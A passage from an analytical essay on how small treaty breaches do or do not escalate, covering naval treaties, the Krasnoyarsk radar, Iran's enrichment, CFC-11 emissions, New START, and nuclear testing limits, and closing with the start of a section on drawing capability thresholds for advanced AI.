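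Many Japanese naval officers had resented the Washington treaty's ratio of three to five since 1922, and they gained influence after the army seized Manchuria in 1931. In October 1934 the naval staff asked for designs for a battleship with 18-inch guns, two inches larger than the treaty allowed. In December Japan gave the required two years' notice to end the treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of a conference on a replacement because the other powers would not grant it parity.

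Britain, the United States and France signed a new treaty anyway, with an escalator clause of its own. When Japan refused in early 1938 to say what it was building, they used the clause to raise the limit for battleships from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. Japan was already building the *Yamato*, which at about 64,000 tons far exceeded even the new limit.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk broke a rule about where radars could be built, not how many. But the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was a regime of partial limits, which allowed each side some missile defences and tried to stop them growing into a nationwide shield. Large radars took five to seven years to build, so an illegal one would be the earliest sign that a country was preparing such a shield.

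Former Soviet officials say they first chose a legal site at Norilsk, in the far north, where permafrost would have made construction slow and expensive. Krasnoyarsk was easier to build on, although it was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border. According to Koch and colleagues, these officials knew that the site broke the treaty and expected the Americans to find the radar quickly and treat the violation as a technicality. American intelligence found it in July 1983, a year or two after construction had begun.

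President Reagan's administration demanded that the Soviet Union dismantle the radar, and refused every compromise. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, and his government offered to stop work on the radar if the United States stopped modernising its radars in Greenland and Britain. He later offered to remove the equipment but keep the buildings if both sides promised to stay in the treaty, and in September 1988 he proposed turning the site into an international centre for peaceful space research. A year later he agreed to dismantle it without conditions. His foreign minister then told the Soviet parliament that the radar had been a "clear violation".

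The United States pressed for the radar's removal mainly by making new agreements conditional on it, but it did not do this consistently. In March 1987 Reagan told Congress that compliance with past agreements was essential for future ones, yet nine months later he signed the INF Treaty while the radar was still standing. In August 1988 American officials said the radar made it impossible to conclude START, the planned treaty on long-range weapons. By early 1990, after the Soviets had promised to demolish the radar, American officials were willing to sign if demolition was making reasonable progress. The two sides signed START in July 1991.

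Ford credits American pressure with the result. Koch and colleagues also give it much of the credit, but they think the Soviet Union might have held out longer without Gorbachev, who wanted better relations with the West and lower military spending. Gorbachev's aims limit what the case can teach, because the only penalty the United States threatened over the radar was withholding future agreements, which only hurts a government that wants them.

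The violations grew somewhat during the dispute. In 1987 the United States accused the Soviet Union of moving parts of a missile-defence system to Gomel, where the treaty did not allow them. The Soviets had destroyed the parts by early 1990, and they never built the nationwide defence that American officials feared.

### Iran's steps after the American withdrawal

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to limit its uranium enrichment in exchange for sanctions relief. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors typically need 3 to 5 per cent, and bombs need about 90. The deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium up to 3.67 per cent and to hold up to the equivalent of 202.8 kilograms of uranium at that level. Iran could also run up to 5,060 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at its main plant in Natanz.

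Iran first exceeded a limit in the nuclear deal in 2016, when International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors twice found that it held slightly more than the permitted 130 tonnes of heavy water, a material used in some reactors. The larger excess was less than 1 per cent. Other governments complained, Iran shipped some of the heavy water abroad, and the dispute went no further.

The United States left the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored its sanctions, although inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran kept to them for another year. It then began to abandon them in announced steps about 60 days apart, to give European governments time to offer economic relief. Iran argued that the steps were lawful because the deal allowed it to stop meeting its commitments if sanctions returned.

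| Date | Limit abandoned | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2019 | Uranium stockpile of 202.8 kg | About 205 kg |
| 8 July 2019 | Enrichment to 3.67% | About 4.5% |
| September 2019 | Research on advanced centrifuges | New models installed |
| November 2019 | No enrichment at Fordow, an underground plant | Enrichment resumed |
| January 2020 | Number of centrifuges | No limit accepted |
| January 2021 | Enrichment to 3.67% | 20% |
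| April 2021 | Enrichment to 3.67% | 60% |

Iran is the clearest case of a trivial excess growing into a dangerous one. Its first overrun was about 1 per cent, and inspectors confirmed it the same day. By June 2025 Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, according to Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran*. By the IAEA's usual measure, that would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

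Even so, Iran announced its breaches because it wanted a reaction, not to test what others would ignore. The United States had already imposed severe sanctions, so the breaches did not follow from leniency in Washington, though the European response was mild. Each side also treated its own moves as replies to the other's. The two largest increases in enrichment came after attacks that Iran blamed on Israel. Parliament ordered enrichment to 20 per cent after assassins killed the country's leading nuclear scientist in November 2020, and enrichment to 60 per cent began days after an explosion at Natanz in April 2021.

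Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. In August Britain, France and Germany triggered a procedure known as snapback, which restored United Nations sanctions a month later without a vote that Russia or China could veto. Iran, Russia and China rejected the restoration as invalid. A second war began on 28 February 2026.

The strikes ended the inspections as well as much of the enrichment. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September 2026 but have not returned to any other site, and that the IAEA can no longer rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material. The agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council that month, for the first time in 20 years. Outlook India notes that the agency does not know where one declared enrichment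 plant is, and that its estimate of 440.9 kilograms is for the stockpile before the first strikes.

*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Western governments pressed for access again on 19 November. Iran replies that it cannot discuss monitoring while others threaten to bomb its facilities. President Trump said in early December that the United States no longer needed an agreement and would maintain its naval blockade, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. Garowe Online's *Iran claims five tankers hit in Hormuz* quotes Iran's foreign minister as saying that officials were debating whether to change the country's nuclear doctrine, though he announced no change. Iran remains in the NPT, though some lawmakers want to leave.

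### A banned gas in the air

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 reduced the production of ozone-depleting chemicals through numerical limits that were lowered in steps. For CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make insulating foam, the limit reached zero in 2010. Old foam and refrigerators would keep leaking the gas for decades, but more slowly each year.

In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that CFC-11 emissions had risen instead of falling. Air samples from remote stations showed that the gas's concentration in the atmosphere had fallen only about half as fast after 2012 as before. The researchers calculated that emissions had increased by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or a quarter, and concluded that somebody was probably making the gas again. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, soon found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using it because it was cheaper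 than the legal substitutes.

Matthew Rigby and colleagues located much of the source in 2019. Stations in South Korea and Japan had recorded pulses of CFC-11 when the wind blew from certain directions. The researchers ran weather models backwards and traced the pulses to eastern China, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Annual emissions there had risen by about 7,000 tonnes, enough to explain at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The researchers could not locate the rest because few stations were close enough to other industrial regions.

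China inspected its foam industry and closed illegal plants. In 2021 Montzka's team reported that global emissions had fallen by 26 per cent between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, roughly the level before the increase. Emissions from eastern China had also fallen back. Some of the illegal gas is still trapped in foam and will leak out over time.

The violators were companies, and the Chinese government had no wish to leave the treaty. Once others could show where the gas came from, the government had more to gain from stopping the factories than from defending them. This is the case that best fits the managerial school, whose members expect openness and help with enforcement to restore compliance. It also depended on luck, because factories that use CFC-11 release some of it into air that anyone can sample. Even so, it took more than five years to notice the increase and publish it.

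### New START without inspectors

The breaches of New START began with its inspections, not its numerical limits. The treaty allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Both governments stopped them in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia later refused to resume them, saying Western sanctions kept its own inspectors from travelling. Russia also accused the United States of exceeding the limits by failing to properly convert 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 bombers to non-nuclear use.

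In January 2023 the United States found that Russia was violating New START by refusing inspections. In February President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, which had no provision for suspension. Russia promised to keep observing the numerical limits and giving notice of missile launches, but it stopped supplying the required data about its forces.

The American response was proportional. According to Johnson's *Sealing Pandora's Box*, the United States also withheld its data and barred Russian inspectors, in ways it could reverse. But it kept giving notice of launches and published the totals for its own forces, which in 2023 included 1,419 deployed warheads against a limit of 1,550. Both sides had stopped some of the measures used to check the limits, while saying that they still kept to them.

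As a result, the State Department could not confirm that Russia was still under the 1,550-warhead limit. Its report for 2024 said Russia had probably been close to the limit for much of the year and might have gone slightly over it at times, but it did not think Russia had gone far beyond it. If there was a breach, it stayed small until the treaty expired, even though both sides knew the expiry date was approaching and relations between them were hostile.

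Writing before the treaty expired, Johnson argued that the United States should keep to the limits afterwards even if Russia did not, unless Russia gained a significant military advantage by exceeding them. The main reason is that extra warheads would help Russia little. A 2012 Pentagon report concluded that even a Russian force well above the limits would hardly affect America's ability to retaliate. The United States could also load thousands of stored warheads onto existing missiles if it needed to, whereas expanding the force by adding missiles and bombers would cost more than $400 billion. Johnson hoped that restraint might also lead Russia to reciprocate, as the Soviet Union had when President George H. W. Bush withdrew short-range nuclear weapons.

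The argument relies on the verification standard that Nitze had defended, detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond. In the START negotiations, Secretary of State James Baker added that the United States should also detect patterns of marginal violations, even those that posed no immediate risk. Under this standard, a government could ignore a single small excess but not a series of them. But a series is hard to detect without inspectors. Satellites can count missile silos but not the warheads inside a missile, so a unilateral policy of keeping to the ceilings works best for the limits on missiles and bombers and worst for the limit on warheads.

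Putin offered to keep to New START's ceilings for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump turned him down. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate", because it left China's growing arsenal and Russia's short-range weapons unrestricted (Fox News, *No limits, no inspections*, 2026). China has refused to join talks while its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones.

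On 5 February 2026, the day New START expired, the United States and Russia agreed to restore high-level military contacts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, a period that ended in August. When Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) quotes no commitment to arms control talks, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

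By December there were still no negotiations. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) proposes that the three countries, with Britain and France, freeze the size of their nuclear forces and add no warheads to existing missiles and bombers. The current size of each country's force would then replace the old ceilings as the limit.

### Tolerated breaches and plans to leave

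| Case | First breach | Time until others knew | Response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties | American carriers about 9% overweight | None, since a footnote disclosed the extra weight | None | American excess did not spread; Japan and Italy built overweight ships, and Japan left |
| Krasnoyarsk | One radar on a forbidden site | One to two years | Pressure, and delay of a new treaty | Soviet Union admitted the breach and dismantled the radar |
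| Iran after 2018 | Stockpile about 1% over | Same day | Sanctions, talks, then military strikes | Enrichment to 60%, then no inspections at key sites |
| CFC-11 | Emissions up by about a quarter | More than five years | Exposure and Chinese enforcement | Emissions back near their earlier level |
| New START | Refusal of inspections | Immediate | Matching suspension of data and inspections | Russia near or slightly over the warhead limit until expiry |

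Tolerance by itself did not make breaches grow in either the American or the Russian case. The United States did not follow the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga* with heavier ships, and Russia's warhead numbers did not climb after 2023, when the United States could no longer check them. Both governments had reasons to stay near the limits that did not depend on punishment. The United States did not want a naval race that Congress would have to pay for, and Russia did not want to give the Americans a reason to load their spare warheads.

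The breaches that grew most, Japan's and Iran's, have explanations other than a tendency for small violations to grow. Japan's officers wanted parity and prepared for it while the London treaty was still in force. They designed the *Mogami* cruisers with 6-inch guns to satisfy the treaty, but made sure that shipyards could later replace them with 8-inch guns, which they did once Japan was free of the limits. Iran used its breaches to bargain for the return of sanctions relief after the United States decided to leave the agreement.

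The two causes are harder to separate in Germany after the First World War, because both were present. The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and barred Germany from having tanks, submarines or an air force. Koch and colleagues describe how the army and its suppliers evaded these limits throughout the 1920s, for example by developing submarines for foreign customers and training pilots in the Soviet Union. The British thought most individual violations unimportant, and few people saw that together they laid the foundation for a large army. Hitler sped up the work in secret and renounced the limits openly in March 1935. Britain and France responded to each new violation by urging him not to go further.

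German officers had never accepted the Treaty of Versailles, and they wanted a bigger army before the Allies tolerated any violations. But Germany partly complied when the Allies threatened to occupy its territory in the early 1920s, so Allied tolerance probably affected how fast and how far the violations went. Something similar may be true of the Soviet Union, whose leaders chose the Krasnoyarsk radar site in 1979 partly because they expected Washington to tolerate it.

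This suggests that governments should pay less attention to the size of a first breach than to signs of what the violator is preparing for. An overweight hull may be a designer's mistake, but a turret ring made to fit a larger gun than the treaty allows makes sense only if someone expects the limit to end. If a government is content with an agreement but exceeds a limit slightly, a complaint can usually bring it back into compliance, as happened with Iran in 2016. If it wants to be rid of the agreement, punishing a small excess may slow it down but may also help domestic advocates of withdrawal.

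### Experiments on escalating dishonesty

Psychologists have tested a similar idea in individuals. In *The Slippery Slope* (2015), David Welsh and colleagues paid volunteers for solving puzzles over three rounds and let them report their own scores. For some, the reward for each correct answer rose gradually, from 25 cents to $2.50. Others could gain nothing by cheating until the last round, when the reward jumped to $2.50. In that round, about 60 per cent of the first group cheated, compared with about 30 per cent of the second. The researchers thought small lies had given people practice in excusing their own dishonesty.

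Neil Garrett and colleagues (2016), in *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty*, asked volunteers to advise a partner on how much money was in a jar of coins. When volunteers stood to gain from misleading the partner, their exaggerations grew during the experiment. Brain scans of some of them showed that activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, declined as they repeated their lies. A larger decline on one trial predicted a larger increase in dishonesty on the next.

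Later findings are inconsistent. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Nils Köbis and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments in which players could bribe an official to win a contract. Players were more likely to offer a serious bribe when the chance came all at once than when they could work up to it through smaller favours. The researchers suggested that one large offence may be easier to justify than a series of small ones. Escalation may therefore depend on the kind of dishonesty and on how the opportunity arises.

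We can learn little about states from these experiments. The volunteers acted alone, for small sums, with no rival watching and no penalty. When a government considers breaking a treaty, its ministries argue about the likely response, and its members change over time. The closest parallel is inside a bureaucracy, where naval designers who have understated one ship's weight may find it easier to understate the next. That could explain Italy's repeated violations, but from the experiments we would expect violations to grow, and Italy's stayed at about 15 per cent.

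### The cases that people remember

Historians of arms control mostly study agreements that went wrong. Koch and colleagues chose four cases with undisputed violations. They acknowledge that this might skew their sample, but argue that agreements nobody ever violated are rare. But testing the claim that small violations grow requires comparing small violations that grew with small violations that did not, and few books cover the second kind.

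The distortion can be large. Suppose governments commit 100 small violations, of which five grow into crises. If historians describe all five crises but only five of the other 95 cases, half of the violations they describe will have grown, although the true share is one in twenty.

Ordinary compliance records have the opposite bias, because they contain many of the easily kept promises that Downs and colleagues described. Small breaches of such promises would seldom grow, because nobody had much reason to break them. If few breaches grew under easy limits, that would be weak evidence that few would grow under hard ones.

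Better evidence is probably in the files of the commissions that the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, set up to handle complaints. Ford mentions that American reports found Russia in compliance with New START up to 2020 despite "implementation-related questions". A fair count would have to include minor disputes like these. The commissions' proceedings are largely confidential, so outsiders know most about the disputes that diplomats failed to settle.

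## Nuclear testing under a zero limit and a 150-kiloton limit

Nuclear testing allows a fairer comparison of rules than the landmine ban and the ceiling on Russian warheads, which apply to different weapons. Since 1958, much the same governments have lived under an informal halt, a ban on some kinds of test, a limit of 150 kilotons and a limit of zero. The comparison is still imperfect, because governments accepted each rule when they thought they could tolerate it, and they agreed on the zero limit after the Cold War had ended.

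### The halt of 1958 to 1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks on a test ban in Geneva on 31 October 1958, and all three stopped testing within days. They did so without a signed agreement or inspectors. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing, but promised to give notice first.

The three governments had agreed to stop all tests, but it was unclear what counted as a test. From January 1960, scientists at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos secretly conducted about 35 experiments to check that an accident could not set off a warhead. Each involved a brief nuclear chain reaction that released less energy than half a pound of high explosive. The administration decided that these were not weapons tests.

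France, which had not joined the halt, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. On 30 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, citing the French tests as one reason. It set off a bomb two days later and carried out nearly 60 tests by early November. One of them, at about 50 megatons, is still the largest man-made explosion. A series that large takes more than two days to organise, so the Soviet military must have been preparing it while the diplomats were still talking.

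The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks but took until April 1962 to resume atmospheric tests. In 1962 the world's nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, more than in any other year. After the zero limit collapsed, the United States and the Soviet Union settled on no looser limit for almost two years, as Schelling's argument about simple limits would predict.

### Three inspections or seven

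As the Geneva talks continued in early 1963, the two sides disagreed about how many on-site inspections to allow each year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three, and Washington wanted seven. Inspectors would have visited the sites of suspicious tremors, because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government could accept and, for Moscow, how much spying it would tolerate.

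American opponents of a complete ban also raised the problem of decoupling, in which a tester sets off an explosion inside a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. The method was real, but how well it would work depended on the geology and on whether a cheat could dig the cavity and contain the explosion unnoticed. According to Daley, opponents of a ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat, while supporters stressed how hard the deception would be to carry out and the consequences of being caught.

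The two sides avoided the dispute by leaving out underground tests. The treaty they signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It required no inspections, because a test in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris that other countries can collect. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. No member has openly tested in the atmosphere, although in 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic that may have been a secret test.

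The partial ban also had an unclear limit, because it forbade underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the tester's borders. Some Soviet and American tests leaked. Each government complained about the other's leaks, but neither claimed they justified a return to testing in the open air, and neither left the treaty. However, both kept developing warheads through underground tests, which account for about three-quarters of all nuclear tests.

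### Estimating a yield from a seismograph

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. They intended the limit to apply from March 1976. The treaty did not enter into force until December 1990, but both governments said in the meantime that they would respect the limit.

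To check compliance, the Americans had to estimate yields from thousands of kilometres away. An underground explosion sends out pressure waves, and seismographs record how much they shake the ground. Seismologists convert the shaking into a magnitude, *m*, on a logarithmic scale, and then use a formula to get from the magnitude to the yield, *Y*, in kilotons. Formulas commonly used for the main American and Soviet test sites are:

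- Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y*
- Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

The formulas differ because the hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs more of the seismic waves than the older, colder rock beneath Semipalatinsk. A 150-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk has a magnitude of about 6.1. Under the Nevada formula, that magnitude corresponds to about 470 kilotons, so a lawful test would look like a gross violation.

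American analysts knew about the difference and corrected for it, but they could not agree on the size of the correction without a Soviet explosion of known yield. An error of only 0.1 in magnitude changes the estimated yield by about a third. The treaty would have helped by requiring each side to hand over geological data and the yields of some past tests, but only once it was in force. The US Senate was reluctant to approve a treaty that it suspected the Soviets of violating. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* describes the treaty as in "Senate limbo" during the Reagan years because of arguments over Soviet cheating.

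Even if yield estimates have no systematic error, a numerical limit leads to accusations when countries test close to it. Suppose an estimate falls within a factor of two of the true yield 19 times out of 20. Half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons will then appear to exceed the limit, and one in 40 will appear to exceed 300 kilotons. A compliant country that tested 20 times at the limit would have about ten readings above it, and its record would look much like that of a country that cheated by testing at 180 kilotons.

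Because designers cannot predict a yield exactly, the two governments had agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. Even so, in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation", while admitting that the evidence was ambiguous. Many seismologists disagreed. The CIA lowered its estimates of Soviet yields in 1986, and in 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with the 150-kiloton limit.

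The two governments eased the dispute by measuring each other's explosions. In August 1988 Soviet scientists attended a test in Nevada, and in September American scientists attended one at Semipalatinsk. The visitors ran an electrical cable down a hole near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortened gave the yield. Seismologists could then compare their distant readings with a yield both sides had measured at the site.

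In June 1990 the two governments signed new rules that allowed such measurements, along with inspections, for larger tests. The Senate then approved the treaty without a dissenting vote. The Soviet Union carried out its last test on 24 October 1990, according to El Comercio's *Rusia advierte contra la reanudación de pruebas nucleares en el mundo*, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December. The numerical limit was therefore in place for most of its life without the verification designed for it.

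### Agreeing on zero

The Soviet Union declared a moratorium on nuclear testing in 1991. The US Congress passed one the following year, and President George H. W. Bush signed it into law. Negotiations on a complete ban began in January 1994. Hall (2026), in *30 years later*, recalls the strain when France and China announced they needed more tests before they could stop. France carried out six from September 1995, and China finished testing in July 1996.

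The nuclear powers at first wanted to permit very small explosions but disagreed on the size. By most accounts the Americans proposed a limit equivalent to about four pounds of explosive, the Russians ten tonnes and the French a hundred tonnes or more. In August 1995 France and the United States both endorsed a limit of zero, and the others followed. This was close to a real trial of Schelling's exercise, and the result matched his prediction.

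India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) in Geneva, where the rules required consensus, so the treaty's supporters took the final text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3 (Arms Control Association, *The CTBT at 30*, 2026). The treaty bans all nuclear explosions but does not define one. The five nuclear-armed members of the NPT understand it to rule out any test with a self-sustaining chain reaction. They may still carry out subcritical experiments, in which conventional explosives compress plutonium but any chain reaction dies away.

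The zero limit has a firm basis in physics, since a chain reaction either sustains itself or does not, but it is much harder to verify from outside. A seismograph cannot distinguish an experiment just below this threshold from one just above it, because the nuclear energy in both may be tiny compared with that of the conventional explosive.

The CTBT is still not in force because 44 named countries must all ratify it first. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* lists the nine whose ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Israel and Iran have signed but not ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted the same status as the United States, whose Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999. However, Russia has kept its monitoring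 stations running, and it completed the last of them a month after withdrawing its ratification.

States that have signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) are not entirely free to test. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) cites a 2016 statement by the five established nuclear powers that a test explosion would "defeat the object or purpose" of the treaty. Signatories have a legal duty not to do this.

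*Good news* (Lendon, 2026) counts 2,055 nuclear tests since 1945, including 1,030 by the United States, 715 by the Soviet Union and 45 by China. Only ten came after the treaty opened for signature in September 1996, all by countries that had not signed it: two each by India and Pakistan in 1998, and six by North Korea between 2006 and 2017. (Some counts are slightly higher because India and Pakistan set off several devices at once.) The rate fell from about 40 tests a year to one every three years.

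### Disputes below 500 tonnes

The treaty's monitoring system, which will have 337 stations and laboratories when complete, monitors the ground, sea and air for explosions and samples the air for radioactive particles and gases. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs it, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in November 2026 that it was designed to detect explosions equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT and can now detect one of 500 tonnes, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb, anywhere in the world. He said this threshold would fall further but never reach zero. For smaller explosions the treaty relies on consultation and short-notice inspections, which cannot begin until the treaty enters into force. About 250 experts were rehearsing an inspection in Namibia when he spoke.

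The most serious accusation against a signatory concerns an explosion of this size. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno of the State Department said that China had secretly carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, its old test site, and had used decoupling to hide it. He also said that China had prepared tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes (Hansler and Atwood, *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*, 2026). Another official later cited as evidence a magnitude 2.75 tremor recorded in Kazakhstan, which he called a "probable explosion" (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). China's ambassador called the accusation unfounded and a pretext for American tests.

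Outsiders have not been able to determine whether the alleged test took place. Floyd's organisation found nothing on that date consistent with a nuclear test, but the alleged explosion may have been too small for it to identify. Tandon (2026), in *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*, reports that a study of satellite images found no unusual activity at the site and no conclusive evidence of an explosion. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, lists three possibilities: the event was below the monitoring threshold, the analysts missed it, or it never happened.

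A tremor this small proves little. The Semipalatinsk formula, extended far below the yields it was designed for, gives a yield of about five tonnes in solid rock for a magnitude of 2.75. In 1966, American scientists set off a small nuclear device in a cavity in a Mississippi salt dome, and the cavity reduced the seismic signal about 70-fold. With that much muffling, an explosion of several hundred tonnes could produce the same tremor. So could a conventional explosion or, if the United States has misread the signal, an earthquake.

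The United States has also accused Russia of very small tests that involved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Russia denies. President Trump cited such programmes when he announced on 29 October 2025 that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing "on an equal basis". Four days later, his energy secretary said the tests under discussion would involve "not nuclear explosions" but the other parts of a weapon (Losey 2025, *Experts*). President Putin responded by telling his officials to prepare in case the United States tested first.

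In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, said the United States was prepared to match the alleged Russian and Chinese tests, though not to return to huge explosions in the atmosphere. He argued that the United States would be at an intolerable disadvantage if its rivals could test undetected while it insisted that "zero means zero" (the Bulgarian site Vesti reports the speech). Yeaw was describing violations that only the other side would know about, which runs against the usual argument that a strict limit makes violations obvious.

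Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, replies that even if China did test in 2020, an American test would do more harm by leading other countries to test in turn. He favours joint measurement, much as in 1988. In 2023 the head of the US nuclear weapons agency suggested that the United States, Russia and China take radiation detectors to one another's subcritical experiments, to confirm that they were subcritical. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported in October that the Trump administration was pressing China for mutual visits to nuclear sites.

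The United States is also trying to improve detection on its own. On 30 September 2026 it set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada to learn how a decoupled nuclear test would appear on sensors, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (2026). In October an official described a very large cavity about 300 metres underground (Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*). Better sensors should make cheating harder to hide. Before the experiment, Kommersant had suggested that a government with its own detection network could also announce a foreign violation without relying on the international network, and then say that it was not the first to test.

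No state has openly resumed explosive testing. The last confirmed test was North Korea's on 3 September 2017, and the gap since then is the longest since 1945. Kimball said in September 2026 that the Trump administration had taken no active steps towards an explosive test that year, though he believed it was still exploring its options. In November a Russian envoy promised a proportionate response to any American test and said it would be too optimistic to rule out a return to testing.

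### Whether zero held better

Both limits held reasonably well. Nobody has shown that either superpower deliberately exceeded 150 kilotons after 1976, and no signatory of the 1996 treaty has openly tested since it signed. But the 150-kiloton limit was far less restrictive, and the United States and the Soviet Union carried out roughly 500 tests under it. It ended the multi-megaton explosions of earlier years but did not restrict most weapons development.

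The zero limit was adopted in easier circumstances than the 150-kiloton limit. The Soviet Union had stopped testing six years before the zero-limit treaty and the United States four years before, so for them the treaty confirmed a halt that the end of the Cold War had already brought about. An earlier halt on all testing, when both sides wanted new warheads, lasted less than three years.

The United States replaced explosive tests with subcritical experiments and computer simulations (TRT World's *Russia and China alarmed by US resumption of nuclear testing*), which it can check against the results of more than a thousand past tests. The experts Losey interviewed therefore thought a general return to testing would mostly help other countries catch up. China has conducted 45 tests, so it has more to learn from a small explosion than the United States does. Some Americans want to test to find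 out how a nuclear blast would affect modern electronics. Palmer Luckey, who founded the arms company Anduril, argues that the models used to predict these effects date from an era of far larger transistors, and that nobody knows how modern equipment would fare (Townhall's *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing* (2026)).

Neither explanation applies to India and Pakistan. Their rivalry did not end with the Cold War, they have very little test data for simulations, and neither has signed the treaty. Yet neither has tested since May 1998. Fear of sanctions and of each other's response may explain this as well as any norm does, but a norm against all testing probably increases the diplomatic damage a test would do. Russia and the United States have not resumed testing either, although relations between them are again hostile and no treaty limits their arsenals.

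The 150-kiloton limit is most comparable to the partial ban of 1963, which bound the same two rivals during the same years. Neither government openly broke either agreement. The partial ban led to complaints about radioactive leaks, whereas the 150-kiloton limit led to a formal charge of cheating and waited 14 years for approval. The partial ban's zero limit on atmospheric tests worked better mainly because such tests are so hard to hide. A complete ban lacks that advantage underground, where the smallest explosions are as ambiguous as yields near 150 kilotons used to be.

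A zero limit reduces what a country can gain by cheating. Under the 150-kiloton limit, a country could have tested a full-sized warhead legally, or exceeded the limit by tens of kilotons without anyone being able to prove it. To avoid detection under a zero limit, it has to keep the explosion below about 500 tonnes or muffle it, which rules out most of what a new nuclear power would need to develop a thermonuclear weapon. But governments can't excuse a slight breach of a zero limit, as the two governments could with the 150-kiloton limit in 1974. As a result, American officials have publicly argued for ending their country's own moratorium on the basis of a single disputed tremor.

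## Where a line for advanced AI could be drawn and defended

The ban on nuclear tests rests on a physical boundary, the self-sustaining chain reaction. Nobody has found such a boundary for AI. Researchers do not know at what level of capability, if any, humans would lose control of AI, and the computing needed to reach such a level falls every year. Economists have studied a similar problem in the laboratory by asking groups to avoid a disaster without knowing exactly where it begins.

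### Thresholds nobody can locate

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, had 500 students play a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, ten at 10 cents and ten at €1. Each chip paid every member 5 cents, no matter who bought it. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15. Players first announced what they intended to buy, but these announcements were not binding.

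When everyone knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of the ten groups reached it. Other groups knew only a range, and a computer drew the threshold from it after they had bought their chips. With a range of 145 to 155, four of the ten groups bought enough to be completely safe, and the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping the loss. With a range of 140 to 160, all ten groups failed. Wider ranges produced almost the same result.

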